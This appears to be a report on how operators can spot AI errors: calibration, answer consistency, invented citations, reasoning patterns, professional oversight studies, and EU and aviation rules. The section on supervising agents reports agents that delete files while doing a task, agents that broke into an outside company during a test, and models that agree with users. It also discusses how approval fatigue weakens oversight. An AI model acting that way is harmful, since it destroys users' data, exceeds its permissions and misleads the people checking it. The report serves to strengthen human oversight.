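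Researchers found that the models they tested were more confident in an answer presented as the model's own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. An operator can use this by pasting a model's answer into a new conversation, as if it were the operator's own, and asking how likely it is to be right.

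In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on some easy ones, so their confidence is least trustworthy on hard tasks, where errors are most common. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models did better on this task than models that answer directly, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2% across all levels of difficulty.

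Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score. This is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than guessing. The score also depends on accuracy, so it does not separately measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

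A model's forecasts of its own success can help rank tasks even when the numbers are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems, all from one branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems that remained after an audit was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

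Treating any forecast below 75% as a warning would have helped an operator very little, even though the AUROC of 0.714 looks respectable. This rule would have flagged 65 of the 78 failures (83%), but also five of the nine successes (56%). About 93% of the flagged attempts failed, compared with 90% of all attempts. The forecasts could help a mathematician decide which problem to give the model first, but a proof still needed checking even when the forecast was high.

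Developers can train models to state doubt more often. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes such training for Llama-3-8B, tested on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The share of wrong answers given with confidence of 50% or less, which is the sensitivity of low confidence as a sign of error, rose from 15% to 87% on one set and from 8% to 96% on the other. High sensitivity alone does not make low confidence a good sign. The trained model was right on only 28% and 36% of the questions, so a model that stated 30% confidence every time would flag all the errors but also every correct answer.

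Uncertain wording has the same limits as a numerical confidence score. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain would help readers judge them. This worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

### Answers that change when someone asks again

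A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If several answers are about equally likely, repeated attempts will give different ones. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If *q* is the share of answers in each group, it is

−Σ *q* ln *q*

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers split five, three and two across three meanings score about 1.03. An operator can do a rough version of this check by asking the same question in several new conversations. Repetition usually doesn't help with a classifier like the head-scan software, because its parameters are frozen and it gives the same scan the same score each time.

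Checking whether a model's answers vary misses errors that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four open models trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, separated right from wrong answers. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54, close to guessing or worse, when the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

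In larger models from the same families, varying errors were much rarer, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. The sign may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models improve, as well as producing more false alarms. The largest model had only 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in current commercial models.

How well a sign works also depends on the subject. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia but only 0.688 on medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 features, including whether an answer survives rewording. The detector's developers also built the test, so independent results may be less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026)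 compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that results depended on both task and model. An operator should therefore test a sign on their own kind of work before relying on it.

Rewording a question can expose errors that repetition misses, such as some of the made-up definitions in *PhantomBench*. But a reworded question may have a different correct answer. Language models also tend to agree with the user, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so if a question hints at the operator's opinion, the model may change a correct answer or confirm a wrong one. Neutral wording prevents some of these errors.

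### Specific claims with no source to open

A language model generates a reference in the same way as any other text, so an invented court case can look just like a real one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who unknowingly submitted a brief citing six court cases that did not exist. The lawyers could have discovered this by trying to look up the cases.

That case dates from 2023, but newer models also make false claims about published work. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's list of open mathematical problems included six that already had published solutions, and the model described five of those six as open. A mathematician who accepted the list could have spent weeks on a problem that was already solved.

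These examples show how the errors happen, but not how sensitive this sign is or how often it raises false alarms. False alarms are probably common, because people and chatbots both make many true statements without giving a source. The most useful claims to check are those the decision depends on, such as a dose, a date or a legal precedent.

A working link doesn't show that a citation supports the claim, because the source may be real but say something else. The operator has to look in the source for a passage that supports the claim. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, citations also make text seem expert, which can discourage people from checking it.

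### Conflict with an independent instrument or record

A measurement or record that does not depend on the AI system's output usually has different errors, so a conflict shows that at least one is wrong. The Geneva residents worked without the software's results, and the published totals imply that the software was wrong in more than nine out of ten disagreements. Such a disagreement is an unusually strong sign, but finding it required a doctor to read every scan. Operators benefit more from records that already exist, such as a patient's previous scan, a bank statement or a vehicle's odometer reading.

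When an AI's decision conflicts with another source, the other source may be wrong, as Waymo's remote agent was about the school bus in Austin. An operator should look for the reason for the conflict before deciding which is right.

Passing a check can mislead an operator if the check tests something slightly different from what the operator wants to know. Khaitan and colleagues checked a model's answers with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Lean accepted the answers to two problems that the researchers later found were missing conditions. One problem allowed a number to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The proofs were valid but did not solve the problems mathematicians had meant to pose, so the researchers did not count them as successes.

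### Disagreement between models

Models trained on different data make partly different errors, so a second model can expose some errors that the first makes every time. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They then trained an error detector on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first one's answers. In one comparison, the detector worked best when the second model was larger and came from a different family. Operators cannot normally see this activity, but the result suggests that a larger model from a different family may be a better choice for checking an answer.

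Other tests found more overlap. On the car wash questions that every model failed, agreement between them would have been false reassurance.

Disagreement between two models produces many false alarms if the second model is much weaker than the first. Suppose the first model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the second is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the first model is wrong in only about 17% of those cases. If both are 95% accurate, they disagree on 9.5% of questions, and each is wrong in half of those cases.

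Operators can also ask a second model to criticise an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in written solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The models' skill varied between datasets, and human experts did better than the best model on some of them. Current models are stronger, but an operator still has to confirm that an error a model points out is real.

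### Patterns in written reasoning

The steps that a reasoning model writes out may contain signs that its answer needs checking, even if they don't accurately describe how the model reached it. The simplest sign is an objection that appears in the steps but that the answer doesn't take into account, as often happened with GLM-5.1 in the car wash study.

In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Sourav and Balwani looked for less obvious signs in how models reason through logic puzzles. For each puzzle, the model had to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The researchers labelled every sentence of the model's reasoning by its role, such as planning, checking a condition or going back on an earlier choice. They measured how often each role occurred, how repetitive the sequence of roles was and when the model began its final answer, then flagged reasoning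 that differed too much from the same model's correct attempts.

On new puzzles, this method flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong attempts, a median of 23 sentences before the model gave its answer. It flagged 78.2% for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7% for the larger Llama3-70B. Sourav and Balwani did not report how often it flagged correct attempts. If a fifth of attempts are wrong and the method flags 80% of those, then 67% of its flags are real errors when it also flags 10% of correct attempts, but only 29% are when it flags 50% of correct attempts.

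The patterns also differ between models. Llama3-8B's wrong attempts were less than half as long as Qwen3-14B's correct ones on the same puzzles, but this was mostly a difference in style, as Llama3-8B's wrong attempts were about as long as its own correct ones. All three models tested this way went back on earlier choices more often in their wrong attempts, though this backtracking might look like care to a person.

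On puzzles with no solution, the early signs were hardly better than guessing. Llama3-70B usually answered that a solution existed, because it checked possible solutions instead of proving that none could work. Asking it to try again from scratch corrected six of 52 such errors, while a prompt to divide the puzzle into cases and look for contradictions corrected 44. The researchers already knew that these answers were wrong, and they did not try the second prompt on correct ones. Even so, an operator who doubts an answer will probably learn more by asking for a specific method than by asking the model to be careful.

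### A recent update

An update can make a system get cases wrong that the old version got right, as happened when Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers. It can also make the system's confidence less reliable. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, the worst of the 15 models and worse than the scores of Google's previous generation. An operator who accepted an older Google model's answers above a certain confidence could not safely have kept the same cut-off for Flash-Lite.

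An update to an AI system is a reason to check a sample of its outputs, because the update applies to all of them and doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. If 59 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the new error rate is below 5%. The check should also include kinds of cases that the old version handled well, because operators are least likely to check those. All this depends on the operator knowing that an update has happened, and suppliers can change an online service without any visible difference.

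### Signs that work with people but mislead with AI

People who do not understand a subject often write about it badly, so **fluency** is some evidence of knowledge in a person. But a language model learns to produce likely text whether or not it is true. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present invented content as fluently as facts, and that users can mistake this fluency for reliability. For example, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded a cipher as a perfect English sentence.

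**A confident tone** from an AI system means little until an operator has compared it with results from the same system. Colleagues can learn something from a person's confidence when they know that person's record. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Llama-3-8B's average confidence in its wrong answers before the extra training was 82% on one set of questions and 85% on the other. In the life-expectancy task, Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of 79.8% and scored 53.0%.

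A person who answers at once often knows the answer, and a long pause can show doubt. A language model takes longer mainly because it writes more text or because the computers are busy, so its **speed** doesn't indicate confidence in the same way. Sourav and Balwani found no clear difference in length between Llama3-8B's right and wrong attempts. More reasoning doesn't always improve the results either. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort.

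**Success on harder tasks** is weaker evidence that an AI can do easier ones than it would be for a person. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine open problems in mathematics but failed to notice that five others already had published solutions. A mathematician who could solve such problems would normally search the literature first. Models have also got some exam questions wrong only after long reasoning, and a StarCraft helper failed when the player had an odd number of soldiers. These failures are further reasons to judge each kind of task separately.

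### High stakes and actions that cannot be undone

A decision with serious consequences may need a check even without a warning sign. In the checking rule, higher stakes raise the loss *L* but don't change the chance of an error *p*. In the earlier example, where a check costs 2 and catches 90% of errors, raising the loss from 30 to 3,000 lowers the threshold for *p* from 7.4% to 0.074%.

High stakes can also justify a second check. If 2% of outputs are wrong, about 0.2% of the outputs that pass the first check are still wrong. That rate is well below the threshold for the smaller loss but well above it for the larger one. The second check should use a different method, because repeating the first may miss the same errors.

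A wrong action does less harm if people notice it in time and can reverse it. An AI agent that deletes files may be as accurate as one that archives them, but only the agent that deletes files needs approval before it acts. An operator can sometimes reduce the possible harm by making a backup or delaying the final step.

Operators can make bad decisions when they confuse the stakes of an AI decision with its chance of being wrong. A doctor who doubts an AI's flag for a suspected bleed because a bleed would be serious may reject a correct flag. The seriousness is a reason to examine the scan carefully, and the doctor should accept or reject the flag based on what the scan shows.

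### A table of signs for operators

| Sign | What it suggests | How to check | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input unlike the training data or outside operating conditions | The system may not have learned to handle such cases | Compare the case with the maker's stated conditions, and check fully if it falls outside them | Misses errors on ordinary inputs |
| Low stated confidence | This output may be less reliable than others from the same system | Compare past confidence with past results, then look for evidence beyond the operator's first impression | Many wrong answers come with high confidence, especially on hard tasks |
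| Answer changes when someone repeats or rewords the question | Several answers were about equally likely | Ask again in new conversations, with neutral wording | Misses errors that the model repeats every time |
| Specific claim with no source to open | The model may have invented the claim | Find the source and the passage that supports it | Many true claims have no source, and a real source may not support the claim |
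| Conflict with an independent instrument or record | At least one of the two is wrong | Find the reason for the conflict before choosing a side | The record may be wrong or may measure something else |
| Disagreement between models | At least one model is wrong | Use a strong model from another developer, then examine the point of disagreement | Models share some errors, and a weak second model raises many false alarms |
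| Ignored objection or repeated changes of course in written reasoning | The answer may not follow from the reasoning | Examine that step, or ask for a specific method | Patterns differ between models, and their false-alarm rate is unknown |
| Recent update | Experience with the old version may no longer apply | Check a new sample, including cases the old version handled well | Does not show which outputs are wrong |

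## Checking at work and the rules on training operators

Looking for warning signs takes time away from the rest of the job. Studies of professionals, though often small, show what they check under these conditions and what they leave out. European law will soon require trained overseers for many AI systems, so it matters whether people can acquire the knowledge it requires and have time to use it.

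### Clinicians who corrected errors but left gaps

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians from nine US medical institutions each spent about eight hours labelling medical notes. They had to mark every phrase that named something clinical, such as a disease or a drug, and link it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. This takes expertise because, for example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

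When a clinician marked a phrase, software offered ten possible labels, and the clinician could choose one or search for another. For common terms that usually have one meaning, such as "hypertension", the software marked the phrase and filled in the label beforehand, so the clinician could accept both with a click. The researchers varied how much help the software gave and how accurate it was.

The clinicians generally noticed when the ten labels were inadequate and searched for a better one. But when the right label was missing from a list where they expected to find it, they accepted poor substitutes. They did change wrong labels that the software had filled in. They were slightly more reluctant to reject a phrase that the software should not have marked, and they marked fewer additional phrases themselves. In exit surveys they said they had been thorough and did not mention any change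 in their behaviour.

A clinician can compare a wrong label on the screen with the note, but a phrase that the software has skipped looks like any other text. A hospital that judged these clinicians by how often they overrode the software would therefore see their corrections but not the skipped phrases they left unlabelled.

Clinicians who had done the task well before were no less prone to misplaced trust or lost initiative, though a study of 18 people could miss a moderate link with skill. The software dates from 2021, but the researchers planted its errors deliberately, so the results reflect the clinicians' behaviour more than the technology. Current language models probably skip fewer phrases, which could make the remaining gaps harder to notice, since people tend to become less watchful as failures become rarer.

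### Twenty minutes for 82 answers

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked specialists in computer science and psychology to check an AI system that used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade student tests. Participants got a sample solution and two exercises with 41 answers each. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer, to find out whether the grades were right.

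Many participants tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches. Some used their understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, some concentrated on borderline cases, and some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. How participants felt about an approach is a poor guide to how many errors it catches. Checking borderline cases makes sense because a small error there can change a student's result. Enjoyment is not a comparable reason to choose a test, and choosing easy tests may rest on human projection.

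Using the AI's weaknesses to choose what to check is closest to what the mathematical models recommend, but someone has to know those weaknesses first. Participants said one of their main needs was insight into the AI's capabilities and decisions. They could hardly have gained this insight on their own in the time they had. If one grade in ten were wrong, someone who spent 30 seconds on each of 40 answers would see only about four errors, too few to show a reliable pattern.

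### Public defenders with a few hours per client

Public defenders in the United States represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some in Utah have had as many as 525 minor criminal cases each, and some in Louisiana as many as 1,000 clients. This leaves a few hours per client. The researchers interviewed 17 current and former public defence workers between March 2025 and March 2026. All had tried AI tools, but 59% had not used them at work, for reasons that included cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor results.

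The interviewees saw the most promise in tools that transcribe, summarise and search large amounts of digital evidence, and they insisted that a person verify the results. Like the clinicians, a lawyer can easily check what the software found but not what it left out, so the time saved depends on the result. If the tool finds a sentence in a ten-hour recording that helps the client, the lawyer can listen to that sentence in a minute. If it finds nothing useful, the lawyer can confirm this only by listening to all ten hours, and the tool has saved no time.

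Lawyers do not always make even the quick checks. By April 2026, a tracker that Cheong and colleagues cite had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified invented citations. They involved 509 lawyers, 16 judges and 803 people who represented themselves. The American Bar Association's guidance tells lawyers to verify all AI outputs, and citations are among the easiest to verify. The incidents show that a professional duty to check is not enough to make everyone do it. They do not show how often lawyers skip the check, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

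Professional courses on AI may not help much either. One interviewee said that many are unhelpful because they concentrate on pitfalls and do not teach practices a lawyer can apply. This is one person's view, but it fits the training experiments, in which people usually benefited from learning to recognise the conditions under which a system fails.

### Whether people can supervise agents

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing the final output is therefore not enough. For example, an agent asked to summarise the files in a folder might write a correct summary but delete the files along the way. Someone who reads only the summary will not notice the deletion, and may be unable to recover the files later. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, so they cannot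 test every possible sequence in advance, and someone has to supervise the agent while it works.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people are badly placed to do this. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. If an agent asks for permission at every step, users suffer "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. People who leave a task to an agent also lose practice at it, a problem Bainbridge warned about in process plants. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that supervising AI weakens the abilities it requires.

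Checking an agent's steps prevents less harm when the user is inattentive. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of doing harm. With no supervision, the chance that at least one step does harm is about 39%. If a user reads and answers a request for each step and stops 90% of the harmful ones, the chance falls to about 5%. If a tired user reads and answers the same 50 requests but stops only 30% of the harmful steps, the chance is about 30%.

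This supports one of the paper's remedies, which is to ask for approval only before consequential actions. If five of the 50 steps could do lasting harm, the user would make five decisions and could give each more thought. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions as a group.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply is stronger, because rapid improvement could also help supervisors if it leads to fewer harmful actions.

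Better explanations and logs can help, but they cannot make up for a supervisor who is exhausted or does not know the subject. Mitchell and colleagues include several tools of this kind among their remedies. They also point out that users need attention to read an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust, as some of the experiments on explaining single answers also found.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated that training can make AI systems follow human intentions so well that the systems need no supervision, though some people expect it to. In July 2026, agents broke into an outside company during a test, which supports their view. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that training on users' ratings can achieve this, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

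Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The claim that supervisors take shortcuts has fairly direct support, as the paper cites work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

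The evidence that supervising agents damages people's abilities is weaker. It comes largely from research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and from users' accounts of their own fatigue. These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. To test the claim, researchers could measure how well people catch errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare the change with that of colleagues who do the same work by hand.

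Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training would favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are sound. Levy and colleagues raised a similar concern about labelling medical notes. Developers use the labels to train new models, so clinicians who simply accept a model's output would pass its mistakes on to the next one.

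Employers can plant known errors in an agent's output to find out whether their supervisors still catch errors. This measures *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. If a supervisor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a short test can only detect large problems. The planted errors should include omissions, since the clinicians had more trouble catching those. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

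### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include those that grade students. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their relevant capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

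These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 4 concerns AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. The 2024 version requires suppliers and professional users of AI to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about it. How much is enough depends on the staff's experience and training and on how they use the system. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it wanted to replace this duty with one requiring itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Employers should therefore check the amended article before relying on the 2024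 wording.

### What the aviation regulator expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and equipment, and its guidance on AI is more specific than the Act. In March 2024, it published *EASA Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (EASA, 2024), which covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. The users may be pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance engineers. The paper is not binding, but companies can use it to see what EASA is likely to expect when they apply for approval.

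How much a system has to explain depends on what it does. EASA asks for no new kind of explanation from a system that only improves the display of nearby aircraft. If a system recommends an airport for a diversion, the pilot needs enough explanation to decide whether to follow it. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, the data it used or the circumstances its developers trained it for. It should be brief when the user has little time, and users should be able to ask for more detail.

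EASA also suggests adjusting the detail of explanations to the user's trust, since someone who trusts a system may accept a shorter explanation. This could backfire, because a pilot who relies on the system too much would get the least information about why it might be wrong.

What users learn in training counts as "latent explainability" because they can later use it to work out why the system did something. For example, a driver could learn in training that the Tesla cannot detect crossing traffic.

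EASA says the system should monitor whether its inputs are within its operating conditions and whether its confidence is high enough, so that users do not have to recognise every failure condition themselves. Users should be told about unsafe conditions in time to act, and their training should include procedures for handling the results of this monitoring. Such a procedure might have helped the people in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment who seemed not to know what to do with a warning. Monitoring still misses errors that the system makes with high confidence on ordinary inputs.

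Under the guidance, companies should also assess whether a system will make its users less able to do the work themselves, and provide training to counter this. Organisations that operate the system should make sure that users' licences take account of AI. Another objective is that a system should carry no risk of creating overreliance. Probably no useful system could meet this objective, since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

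EASA has since proposed more detailed rules. In November 2025, it responded to the AI Act with a notice of proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent.

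*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An authority that grants this exemption should ask for evidence of the verification, since the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study also believed they were thorough.

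### Whether the rules fit the work

People can learn a system's limits if someone describes them in a usable form, such as a list of typical errors and the conditions under which they occur. Article 14 does not specify the form. A supplier could give only a system's overall accuracy, and a course could cover only how neural networks work, but an overseer would not learn from either which outputs to check. EASA's procedures for specific warnings are closer to a usable form. Operators also have less to remember if the maker prevents a system from running outside the conditions it was designed for, as the NTSB asked carmakers to do.

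It is easy to teach people about automation bias, but the 2010 review of decision aids concluded that knowing about the bias does not prevent it. Changing the task may work better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which keeps the AI from influencing that first judgement. But this takes as long as doing the work without AI. A hospital could find time to do it for a sample of scans, but a public defender with 525 cases rarely could.

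The duty to notice anomalies assumes that errors are visible. Clinicians corrected wrong labels without much difficulty, so the power to override helped them with those errors. To find omissions, someone has to examine material the system passed over, such as unflagged scans or unmarked text. An organisation can do this by checking random samples, but it has to set aside time for the work.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 says how much time an overseer must have. Faas and colleagues told their participants that university rules required a person to check the grades. In their exercise, the person checking had less than 15 seconds for each answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe,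 and they include time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight.

They also divide the work among several people, which makes it more realistic to expect them to know enough. In their example of a head-scan tool, radiologists correct individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for changes in the system's accuracy. If each of ten radiologists finds three errors a month, none of them is likely to see a pattern soon, but a safety officer who collects all 30 may see one within weeks. The officer can then tell the radiologists which scans to check, and start a new list when the supplier updates the software.
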